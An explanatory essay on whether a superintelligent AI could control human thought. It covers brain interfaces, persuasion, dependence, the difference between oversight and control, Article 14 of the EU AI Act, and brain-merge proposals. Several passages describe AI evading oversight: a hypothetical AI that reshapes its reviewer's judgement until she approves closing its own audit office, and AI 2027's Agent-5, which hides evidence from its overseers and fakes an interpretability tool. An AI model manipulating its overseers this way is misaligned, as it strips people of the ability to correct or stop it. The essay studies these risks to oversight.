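# Human Enhancement and Loss of Control: Could a Superintelligent AI Come to Control Human Thought?

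## What it would mean for an AI to control human thought

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities, here mainly thinking, memory and judgement, above their ordinary range. Some of the current interest in it comes from artificial intelligence. Some people expect AI to overtake human thinking and want to connect human minds to it so that humanity keeps up. Others fear that such a connection, or even reliance on AI without one, would let a very capable system decide what people believe, want and approve of.

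In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, Al-Rodhan imagines an AI far beyond human intelligence that becomes sentient, forms its own goals and treats people as obstacles, resources or instruments. He writes that it might control them through cognitive manipulation, brain-computer interfaces or physical coercion by robots. Coercion by robots is a different subject, because a prisoner can obey a guard and still think what he likes. The narrower claim about thought is that a superintelligent AI could gain "control of cognition", a lasting ability to steer what people believe, want or decide towards a target they did not choose and cannot effectively resist.

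Each part of the definition excludes some kinds of influence. A single successful lie doesn't count as control because it isn't lasting. An app that nags a smoker until he quits doesn't count if he asked it to, because he chose the target himself. Most advertising fails the last condition because people can and do ignore it.

### Superintelligence, enhancement and brain interfaces

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans in practically every cognitive task. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a study of using AI to augment the intellect, quotes a similar definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who left open how such a system would work and whether it would be conscious. An AI could therefore be superintelligent without being sentient, and Al-Rodhan's machine with a will to dominate is only one version of the claim. The website Keep the Future Human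 uses a stricter definition, which requires more capability than large groups of top human experts would have if they combined their abilities. The difference matters for oversight, because a group of experts might still be able to check the work of an AI that meets only the first definition.

An AI can also be superhuman in only a narrow domain. Erler and Müller give the example of AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi better than any human and does nothing else. An AI that was superhuman at persuasion and mediocre at everything else would not meet the definition of superintelligence, but it could still do much of what the claim describes.

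Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from a tool, which produces the result on the person's behalf. A calculator, for example, multiplies two large numbers correctly but doesn't make its user better at multiplying. Erler and Müller suspect that the nearest-term AI advisers will be similar and may improve decisions without improving the person who makes them. A person who relies on such an adviser gets better answers but doesn't become better at noticing bad ones.

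Enhancement appeals as a safety measure because of the gap between people and AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. The company adds that the limits could shift as human capabilities grow. By that reasoning, we could narrow the gap by raising human ability or by slowing the AI.

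A brain-computer interface is a device that connects brain activity directly to a computer. It can read brain activity, which means recording and decoding it. For example, when a paralysed person imagines moving a hand, electrodes record the pattern of activity and software uses it to move a cursor. An interface can also write, which means changing brain activity through methods such as electrical stimulation. A two-way interface does both.

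Cinel, Valeriani and Poli (2019), in *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, compare the main methods of reading from and writing to the brain, all of which involve trade-offs. Electrodes on the scalp track brain activity from moment to moment but show only roughly where a signal comes from. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, locates activity better but is slower and needs bulky equipment. Electrodes inside the brain can record a single neuron or a few, but they require surgery and cover a very small region. For writing, a magnetic coil on the scalp induces currents in the tissue below but cannot target much less than a cubic centimetre of it, while deep brain stimulation sends pulses from implanted electrodes, mostly to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Cinel and colleagues found that, among methods that work from outside the skull, those for writing were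 generally coarser than the best ones for reading, with focused ultrasound a possible exception that was still experimental. Whatever has changed since 2019, a device that can detect a brain state may have no means of producing it.

Merging goes further than either job. Its advocates hope to join a human mind and an AI so closely that they work as one agent. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes the aim as a symbiosis in which human intuition and machine intelligence complement each other.

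### What a controller does

An engineer would call a household thermostat a controller. It measures the room's temperature, *y*, subtracts it from a target, *r*, and switches the heating on or off according to the error, *e* = *r* − *y*. Then it measures again. With a target of 20 degrees and a reading of 18, the error is 2 and the heating comes on. When the reading reaches 20, the error is zero and the heating goes off.

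Suppose someone then opens a window. The reading drops, the error returns, and the thermostat turns the heat back on. It has no information about windows, but it corrects for this one because it measures the result of its own action. Engineers call this a closed loop. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it puts out the same heat whether the window is open or shut.

A control loop could regulate a person's mood or opinion in the way a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. The target might be "calm" or "thinks well of the government". The sensor might be an electrode, or software that tracks the words the person types and how long they linger on a page. The action might be a pulse of current or a well-chosen message. A friend who argues the other way over dinner would disturb the loop as an open window disturbs the room's temperature. The next morning, the loop would detect the change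 and push the person back toward the target, even with no record of the dinner.

Erler and Müller describe a proposal for something similar but milder, in which interfaces could monitor employees' brain activity and automatically adjust conditions such as room temperature to make each worker as efficient as possible. The system would still adjust the heating, but it would measure the worker's brain activity instead of the room's temperature, and the employer would choose the target.

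Whether a closed-loop brain interface controls a person's thought depends on who sets its target and who can turn it off, as well as on the technology. Erler and Müller also discuss interfaces for attention. One kind would boost a person's focus by stimulating her brain, and another would only alert her when her mind wandered. If she sets the target and can take the device off, she controls it. If the target came from elsewhere and she could not switch the device off, the same hardware could be used to control her thinking.

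Controlling a person's thoughts differs from controlling a room's temperature because people have views about what they ought to believe and want, and the control loop would act on those views too. A loop that worked well might therefore lead people to approve of it, so asking them whether they approve would be a poor test.

Nobody can measure beliefs as cheaply and accurately as a thermometer measures temperature, which is a single number. Beliefs also depend on one another, and the same message can move two people in opposite directions. A thermostat with an inaccurate gauge or a weak heater does not hold its target temperature, and there is no reason to expect a system that misreads people or barely influences them to control their beliefs any better.

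### Four degrees of influence

Most influence falls well short of a closed loop with someone else's target. It helps to separate informing, persuading, making dependent and controlling.

A weather app that forecasts rain at four o'clock informs its user, but it isn't designed to make her take an umbrella or leave it at home.

Persuasion starts with a target, a belief or choice that the persuader wants to bring about. A sales chatbot on a shop's website recommends the more expensive washing machine, gives reasons, and tries another if the first doesn't work. This has some of the structure of a feedback loop, but the chatbot can't control whether the buyer closes the page, reads reviews elsewhere or asks her sister.

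Dependence is different from steering and can occur without it. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to cross her own city without it, or tell whether a route is a bad one, even though it has only ever taken her where she wanted to go. Erler and Müller treat AI advisers as the next step from familiar tools like GPS, with advice that may extend from restaurants and investments to moral questions. A person who could no longer weigh a moral question unaided would be in the same position as the driver, with more at stake.

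Everyday life offers few clear examples of control. Perhaps the closest is a parent settling a baby. The parent listens, rocks the cradle, and repeats this until the crying stops. The baby did not choose sleep as the goal and cannot leave. Even so, the parent fails on many nights, and this kind of control ends as the child grows up.

For an AI to stand in that relation to adults, several things would have to be true together:

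- It could measure what people believe, want or decide well enough to tell whether its last action had worked.
- Its actions would move them reliably, and with more force than everything else that acts on them, including family, rival sources, other AI systems and their own second thoughts.
- It would go on correcting for months or years.
- People would be unable to get out, whether because they noticed nothing, could not manage without the system, or had no means of switching it off.

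Persuasion and dependence together come closer to control than either does alone. Persuasion can steer what people think, but it has trouble meeting the last condition. Dependence does nothing to meet the first two conditions, but it keeps people from escaping the AI's influence.

An AI might control a population's thought without controlling every person's. A thermostat can keep a house at 20 degrees on average while a corner of the hall stays cold. Similarly, a system that steered a population might need to maintain only an election result or a public mood, even if many dissenters saw exactly what was going on. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, raises a related worry that billions of people who use the same assistants may drift towards the same patterns of thought. This drift has no target and so is not control, but it would leave a later controller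 with fewer differences between people to allow for.

### Routes and controllers

The most literal route is a device in the brain. A two-way interface reads and alters brain activity in the same place, and its signals reach the brain directly, so the person has no statement to disagree with. How much such a device could change a person's thinking depends on how well it can write to the brain, and present devices write far less than this scenario requires.

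An AI could influence human thought through conversation, without surgery, by learning what a person thinks from their replies and choosing its answers to change it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a proponent of this view who thinks that an AI that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. This is a conjecture about systems nobody has built, and experiments showing that today's chatbots shift some opinions bear on it only indirectly.

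The slowest route is gradual dependence. Gesnot starts from cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving memory, calculation or decisions to a machine, and warns that faculties people stop using may weaken. People take each step because it is convenient, and the system they come to rely on gains the ability to steer them, even if no one intended it. This route can also lead to another, since a person who relied on an AI for her judgement might well take its advice on whether to have an implant.

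Along any of these routes, the controller could be the AI itself, pursuing a goal no human set, or a person, company or state using the AI as a tool. Erler and Müller point to small-scale versions of the second case. A firm might program its AI adviser to nudge users towards whatever suits the firm, or a malicious outsider might hijack a brain-computer interface.

The remedy depends on whether an AI system pursues targets of its own or its owner's. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it affects want or would endorse. Work on alignment addresses an AI with its own targets. A system that faithfully carries out its owner's wishes doesn't pose that problem for the owner, and it may give the owner the means to control everyone else. Some cases fall in between. A company might ask only for more time spent in its app, and the system might achieve this by making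 users anxious, because anxious users stay longer, even though nobody chose to make them anxious.

Control of thought also differs from loss of control in the usual sense, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the AI commentator Zvi, describes a dispute of late 2026 over plans to let AIs take charge. People who handed their government over to AIs would keep their own minds and could come to regret it bitterly. People whose opinions a system steered, by contrast, might keep every legal power they now have, including the power to review and correct AI, but use those powers as the system's target required.

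### The state of AI in late 2026, and four positions

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence exists. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which covers events of November 2026, calls it hypothetical and notes that it has no agreed technical threshold. Current systems are strong but uneven. On research tasks that take a person two to four hours, internal estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put its agents' success rate at 46% in October, up from 23% in March, with humans still central to the work. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

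People take four positions on whether AI could come to control human thought. Advocates of enhancement hold that people who raise their own abilities can stay in control of AI, and *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) presents brain interfaces as a countermeasure. Opponents of merging with AI reply that the interface would give the AI, or whoever runs it, direct access to the brain. Others think implants are irrelevant because AI could control thought without them, through language and dependence. Sceptics doubt that the scenario is likely enough, or distinct enough from other dangers of advanced AI, to deserve much weight among catastrophic risks.

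## Why human oversight is not the same as human control

A person can watch everything an AI does and still be unable to stop it. Even if she can stop it, she may never want to, and if the AI has shaped what she wants, her power to stop it protects nobody. Laws and company policies that provide for "human oversight" often don't specify which of these problems they address, if either.

### Acting in time

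Manheim and Homewood (2025) found in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that people who write about AI policy often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and proposed a way to separate the two. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures, either before a system runs or while it is running. Oversight either happens after the fact or is part of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair the damage and give firms reasons to avoid the next one. The distinction draws on research into company boards, where one definition of control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means monitoring what others do.

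At a swimming pool, the fence and the lifeguard are controls. The fence keeps small children out, and the lifeguard reaches a struggling swimmer in time. An inspector who reads the accident book every month provides oversight. She may get the fence raised, but she can't help the swimmer who got into trouble last week.

To control a system, people must either define in advance what it may do or judge its actions as they happen. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to watch, but engineers can set its limits beforehand because they know the system and the conditions it will run in. An AI that takes many kinds of action in changing surroundings is much harder to limit in advance, and Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control the most advanced systems.

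They also divide oversight into active forms, in which people monitor or probe the system, and passive forms, in which people get involved only when something needs their attention. Either kind can be preventive. The examples below are theirs.

| Form of oversight | Example | What it needs in order to help |
|---|---|---|
| Active and preventive | Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults | Someone who can fix the fault or restrict the system |
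| Passive and preventive | Anomaly detection, which alerts a person when the system behaves oddly | Someone who can step in once the alert arrives |
| Remedial | Patching wrong decisions, liability for harm, appeals to a human | Harm that people can still undo or compensate |
| After the event, without repair | Reports of accidents and near misses | Honest reporting, and firms that act on it |

Both preventive forms of oversight depend on control. When a red team finds a dangerous fault, someone must still repair it or hold back the release to prevent harm. If people cannot switch a system off, an alarm only tells them what is about to happen.

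The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager could call the inspector an overseer who stands outside the line and removes faulty products, or could treat the line and the inspector as one system, which makes the inspection a control. The factory is the same under both descriptions, so a firm that says it has human oversight has told us little until it explains what the human can do and when.

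### The person in the loop

A common safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person whose decision forms one step in an automated process. Manheim and Homewood warn that some of these people are included only as a formality. The designers built the process around the computer's decision and did not allow for the person to disagree with it. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can provide real control, but a firm has to design for it and show that it works. The person must understand what the system is doing and have enough time to use that understanding.

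In another arrangement, the human is "on the loop", watching an automated system and stepping in when needed. Aircraft guidance systems operate within set limits on altitude, speed and weather, and medical infusion pumps operate within permitted dose ranges. People monitor both continuously, but failures still happen when they misunderstand one another or have heard so many alerts that they stop responding.

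People who oversee AI can struggle to understand its work as well as to pay attention to it. When a language model changes the code of a large program, automated tests can check the result, but a person watching the changes learns little, because even the program's developers often don't know what a change will affect. One person can also examine only so much in a day. A reviewer who can't follow the work has to rely on an account of it, and the easiest one to get is the AI's own.

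### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and derives from that purpose four conditions that an overseer must meet.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. A stop button that isn't connected to anything gives her only a "pseudo-option".
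- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is near and which action would avert it. She doesn't need to know everything.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through. Someone whose job is to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find it so dull that their mind wanders however hard they try. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure would also defeat this condition.
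- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use his power to reject the applicants of colour it ranks highly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. They therefore summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In their view, oversight can be more or less effective, so an overseer might be adequate for a hiring tool but far from adequate for a power station.

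Their examples of lost self-control all involve someone who is distracted or impaired, and in most of them a colleague could see the problem. An AI that influenced what its overseer wanted could cause the same condition to fail even if the overseer was alert, sober and hard-working.

### A reviewer who wants whatever the system proposes

Suppose an AI drafts a city's spending decisions. A human reviewer must sign each one before it takes effect, and she can veto any of them. A log records each decision, the stop button works, and an auditor checks the log every three months.

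For two years, the AI has also written the reviewer's briefings. It has learned which arguments move her and which objections she tends to raise, and its briefings have gradually changed her view of what a city should spend money on. It now proposes closing the office that audits it. Two years ago she would have refused, but she spends an afternoon on the file, finds the case convincing and signs.

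No procedure has failed. Her veto would have worked, and she did not rush. She sincerely wants what is best for the city. Even her self-control looks intact, if that condition requires only that she could have refused and would have followed through.

However, Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean "guidance control", a term from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, a person guides an action when it comes from a decision-making process that is her own and responds to reasons. If the AI has shaped the reviewer's thinking so that she reaches the AI's answer whatever the reasons against it, she no longer guides her decisions in this sense. The influence can also undermine the other conditions. If the briefings gave her false beliefs about the audit office, she lacks epistemic access. If they changed her priorities, her intentions may no longer fit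 her role, however sincere they are.

Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. We can read these as the share of cases people review, the share of failures they notice in those cases and the share of noticed failures they correct. With invented figures of 90%, 80% and 50%, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so supervision corrects 36% of failures. In our example, the reviewer no longer sees a certain kind of decision as a failure, so detection for that kind is zero and supervision corrects none of those failures. Hiring more reviewers to raise coverage would make no difference if the AI briefed them too.

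The example simply assumes that the AI has this much influence. How far real systems shift their users' judgement is a matter for measurement.

### Would a different judgement have changed the decision?

The reviewer has some control over a decision if it depends on her own judgement, meaning the judgement she would form without the AI's influence. We can test this by asking whether the decision would change if that judgement were different and the proposal stayed the same. If she would sign either way, she has no control over the decision.

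Suppose the AI makes 1,000 proposals, and without its influence the reviewer would approve 990 and refuse 10. If she is independent, the log shows 990 approvals. If the AI controls her judgement, it shows 1,000. Approval rates of 99% and 100% give an auditor little reason to prefer one reviewer to the other, and a very good system would deserve a high rate anyway. But one of the ten proposals she would have refused may be to close the audit office. If the AI never proposed anything she would have refused, the two logs would be identical, even though only the independent reviewer would have stopped a bad proposal.

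It is hard to say what a reviewer's uninfluenced judgement would be. Nobody forms opinions without influence, and a reviewer who learned nothing from the AI might know too little about its proposals to judge them. We could compare her opinions with those she held two years ago, but people learn, and some of her new opinions may be better. We could compare them with the opinions of people who have never used the system, but those people may know less than she does and disagree with one another. We could also tell her exactly how the AI influenced her and ask whether she still agrees. That is fairer to her, but if the influence went deep enough, it would have shaped this answer too.

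Lawyers face a milder form of this problem with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that calling a decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. They discuss a hiring tool that its maker considers fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, it fails this test, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. An overseer who lets the result stand may be biased towards the machine or may be applying a different, defensible standard.

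Some checks avoid part of the difficulty. Sterz and colleagues mention having overseers make up their own minds before they see the AI's output, so that it can't anchor them. A judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending, for example, is more likely to think the risk high. This check reduces the influence of a single output, but it would help much less with our reviewer, who after two years of briefings might write down the AI's answer before seeing it. An auditor could instead have her receive opposite proposals some weeks apart, each with an equally skilful briefing. If she approved both and nothing relevant had changed, she would be approving whatever was proposed. The auditor wouldn't need to know which proposal was right, but would need briefings as persuasive as the AI's own.

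### Approval in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a more extreme case. It is fiction written as a forecast, in which an invented company's AIs overtake the people who built them. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and aim for predictive accuracy, but they also describe their task as impossible, and they wrote two endings. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

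In the *AI 2027* ending where companies and countries keep racing, an AI named Agent-5 wins over the committee that oversees it. It works out what evidence would make the committee halt the project and ensures that none appears. It also builds a tool for inspecting AI reasoning that is accurate in every test case but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. Senior officials come to depend on its advice and talk to it for hours a day. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and other AIs still nominally monitor it. In practice, the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations", and the monitoring no longer works.

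Two years later, a successor AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the world it then builds, bioengineered human-like creatures sit in something like offices, read reports of what is going on and approve of everything. The story describes them as being to humans what corgis are to wolves, rather than as the former overseers with changed opinions. Their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

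Unlike the reviewer in the city, these creatures never had a judgement of their own that might have differed from the AI's, so our test has nothing to compare their approval with. Their approval also has no effect on what happens, although someone who counted approvals would conclude that this world was perfectly supervised.

The officials of 2028 are a more informative example of control of thought, because they are still human and could still refuse. Agent-5 manages them by giving good advice, trading favours and controlling what evidence they see. AI 2027 supposes that this would work on nearly everyone in power, but a story can't show that it would.

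### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that these include safety components of certain products, as well as systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that high-risk systems make up 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

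- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

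Article 14 is titled "Human oversight", but the powers it covers to override and stop the system are control in Manheim and Homewood's terms. The article therefore requires more than having someone read reports afterwards.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that June the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in late July that the amendments were in force. The law firm VdA says the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of products.

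The part of Article 14 most relevant to the reviewer in our example is its mention of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the duty is only to make people aware of it. Awareness wouldn't help our reviewer much, because automation bias usually means paying too little attention, and she spent an afternoon on the file and agreed with it. The power to override doesn't help either, because she doesn't want to use it. Sterz and colleagues found that their condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the article, which deals with what people can do rather than what they want. A second reviewer might catch the problem, but only if the same AI had not shaped his judgement too.

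Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 more strictly. They argue that because it demands effective oversight, a provider can't satisfy it with a warning notice that changes nobody's behaviour. On this reading, a court might find that oversight isn't effective when the system controls the overseer's judgement. This would be difficult to prove. One decision rarely shows bias, and rerunning the whole process as an experiment would probably cost too much, so courts would have to rely on experts who examined the conditions of the work. An expert might notice from the time stamps that an official had approved each file in four seconds, but our reviewer's time stamps would raise no such concern.

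The law also divides responsibility awkwardly. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, which decides how much work each overseer has. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this organisation should share the duty, because another article requires it to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty clearly covers a separate AI assistant that the overseer consults about her work. The Act also bans some manipulative AI practices, but that ban isn't a test of whether an overseer's judgement is still her own.

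### What oversight can still do

Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight because it sometimes fails. They cite research in which human operators caught errors by automated systems. The evidence is mixed overall, though, and people also override correct outputs. Better design can help. In one method, the machine produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people and machines together made more accurate decisions this way than when the person could choose any answer.

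Oversight can be useful even when it comes too late to prevent a failure. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment the next day may still be able to reverse it. Manheim and Homewood add that even when nobody can undo the harm, the prospect of a review can give managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand, and the review itself can help the firm avoid repeating the failure and warn other firms. They therefore object to settlements that keep accidents secret.

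The other ending of *AI 2027*, also fictional, shows how oversight can lead to control. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down while some members are still worried about the AI. Researchers isolate copies of the AI, ask each the same questions and catch them in contradictory lies, and the company shuts it down. The investigation is a form of oversight, and it works because the investigators can still be alarmed by what they find and someone has the power to act on it.

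Oversight also assigns responsibility. An injured person can use a log of approvals to identify whom to make a claim against, and the prospect of a claim gives the firm a reason to take care. But if the AI has influenced the reviewer, the log may lead to the wrong person. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a reviewer without self-control isn't morally responsible for the decision, even though she signed it. Their account does allow several people to share responsibility, so an investigator could also consider whoever built the AI or chose to let it write her briefings.

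Manheim and Homewood conclude that passive oversight can't prevent a loss of control over AI. It can correct harm afterwards only while someone can still recognise the harm and undo it. In our city, an outside auditor might notice a year later that the audit office had closed, and the council might reopen it. If the auditor, the council and the voters all relied on the same AI for their briefings, they might see no reason to reopen it.

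## The case that enhancement would keep people in control

The reviewer in our example relied on the AI's briefings because she couldn't work through its proposals unaided. Advocates of enhancement would improve her own abilities, or connect her mind to an AI that worked for her. Put as strongly as possible, their argument has four steps:

1. AI will surpass unaided human thinking by a wide margin, and nobody will prevent it.
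2. People who fall that far behind can't supervise AI, because they can neither follow its reasons nor keep up with its pace.
3. A better brain, or a faster link between the brain and a computer, would narrow the gap.
4. An AI that was part of a person would act on that person's wishes, so nobody would have to supervise it as a separate agent.

An advocate doesn't need all four. If enhancement made people clever enough to supervise AI, the AI could stay in its data centre. If an AI worked as part of a person, she might not have to keep up with it, just as she doesn't have to keep up with her own visual cortex.

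### Musk's argument from bandwidth

Elon Musk told the blogger Tim Urban why he founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). He expected AI to surpass human intelligence "by a lot", after which a small group might monopolise its power or the AI might go rogue. He had tried to raise the alarm, found that it made no difference, and decided to help develop AI in a better way instead. He said that people who didn't merge with AI would end up useless or like a house cat, and that the house cat was a good outcome.

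Musk's case rests on bandwidth, the amount of information a link can carry in a given time. Someone using a phone communicates by moving two thumbs. Musk thought this would be so slow for an advanced AI that it would carry on by itself. He argued that the more separate the AI was from people, the more likely it would be to turn on them, and that a fast enough link would make it part of them.

Urban explains the idea with two parts of the brain. The limbic system produces urges such as hunger and fear, and the cortex does most of what we call thinking. People experience both as themselves, so they say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Musk wanted the interface to add a third layer, an AI that would feel just as much like the person. When the AI solved a problem, a user would say "I got it", and when it disagreed with her, she would feel she was arguing with herself.

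To prevent a monopoly, Musk proposed giving this layer to everyone who wanted it. He imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future". If everyone is Superman, as Urban puts it, no single Superman can easily do harm on a large scale. Billions of people with separate AI assistants could also keep one another in check, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on implants. In both cases, the AIs have to serve their owners and differ enough that they don't all fail together.

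Musk still defends the idea. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. On its website, Neuralink more modestly offers the chip as a way to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*. In 2017 Musk thought people without disabilities might be able to use such a device in eight to ten years. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, now hopes to implant one in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*.

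### "The AI would be me"

Urban found the idea hard to grasp. At first he could only picture an AI whose voice he heard in his head. Then one night it made sense to him, and he wrote, "The AI would be me." The next day he tried to explain this to a friend, and they both ended up confused.

Even if the AI did feel like part of her, it might not do what she wanted. A person's urge to put off work feels like her own, yet it still keeps her from doing what she planned. Musk's comparison is also less reassuring than he suggests. He said the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which makes the AI the more intelligent of the two. The cortex often serves the limbic system, by finding it food and keeping it out of danger, but it also overrules it. A man on a diet feels hungry and doesn't eat because he thinks he knows better. An AI that treated its owner's wishes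 the same way would sometimes refuse them for her own good.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav calls the comparison "leaky" for a related reason. A badly aligned AI would be a more intelligent optimiser than the person, with goals of its own, whereas the limbic system is not that kind of optimiser in relation to the cortex. The parts of a brain also develop together in one body and die together, while an AI gets its goals from training, before it is connected to a person.

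niplav's main complaint is that nobody has explained what merging would consist of, and the post tries to supply some possibilities:

- **The person supplies the values.** The AI shows her possible outcomes, the interface reads how much she likes each one, and the AI pursues those she rates highest.
- **The person watches the AI think.** She follows its reasoning in real time through the interface and objects when it starts to go wrong.
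- **The person does some of the thinking.** Humans with interfaces take over the parts of the work where a badly aligned AI would be most dangerous, such as long-term planning.
- **The person can overrule the AI.** She replaces its chosen action with her own.

Each of these would give the person something to do, but each has a weakness if the AI's goals differ from hers. An AI that can influence how she feels about an outcome can raise its own ratings. An AI constrained by a planner or a veto has a reason to get rid of it. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or doesn't single-mindedly maximise anything, and nobody yet knows how to specify the second kind. The fourth step of the argument therefore assumes much of what the merger was supposed to achieve.

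Advocates could answer that joining an AI to a person's mind would itself align the AI. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that anchoring an AI to our thoughts and desires would tie its motives to ours more strongly than programming could. That might be right if the AI learned what to want from the person while they were joined, somewhat as the parts of a child's brain develop together. It is less plausible if the AI was already finished when it was connected. Strad leaves the question open, asking whether being connected to a superintelligence would give us full control of it.

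### Altman's merge

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that humans and machines should become one team, because two species that both want to be dominant are going to fight. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humanity would serve as the "biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed) for digital intelligence.

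Musk wanted the link to be fast, but Altman counted much looser connections as merging. He included both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He admitted to having "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do".

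These are odd examples for anyone who hopes that merging will keep people in control, because in each of them the machine steers the person. They fall short of control of cognition, since Altman noticed what was happening and tried to resist, but they show that a merge in his sense can go ahead while human control declines. He argues that merging would end conflict, but conflict can also end because one side no longer has a will of its own. In June 2025, TechRadar quoted him again as still expecting a gradual process, in which "the merge happens slowly".

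Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to build the interface. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI would help fund the company, and said that Altman co-founded it "in a personal capacity". Dazed reported that Merge Labs had raised $252 million in total and that OpenAI was the largest investor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company aims to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue.

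Merge Labs' stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI expects the interface to give people a natural way to interact with AI, but does not claim that it would keep a superintelligence under control. OpenAI also expects AI to interpret the user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". This is harmless when the user is moving a cursor, because she sees at once when it moves the wrong way. With a vaguer wish, such as wanting to be a better parent, the AI would act on its own estimate of what the user meant, and she might have no clear idea of her own to compare it with.

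### How much a faster link would help

In *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019), Martins, Angelica and colleagues propose an extremely fast link between the brain and a supercomputer. It would use three types of tiny robot, none of which has been built. The robots would travel through the blood vessels into the brain and settle inside neurons, inside the supporting glial cells and beside synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals on. They would send up to 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second to the supercomputer through optical fibres. Martins and colleagues thought it conceivable that this technology would arrive within 20 to 30 years, and expected it to give people instant access to almost any human knowledge and a direct connection to AI systems.

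The figure of 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> is close to their estimate of all the electrical information the brain processes in a second. Most of that isn't a message to anyone, and it includes the signals that keep a person upright in her chair. A link that carried all of it would give the AI a great deal of information about her, but it wouldn't by itself help her understand the AI's reply. An engineer checking a plan for a bridge takes in the page quickly but needs time to work out whether the bridge will stand.

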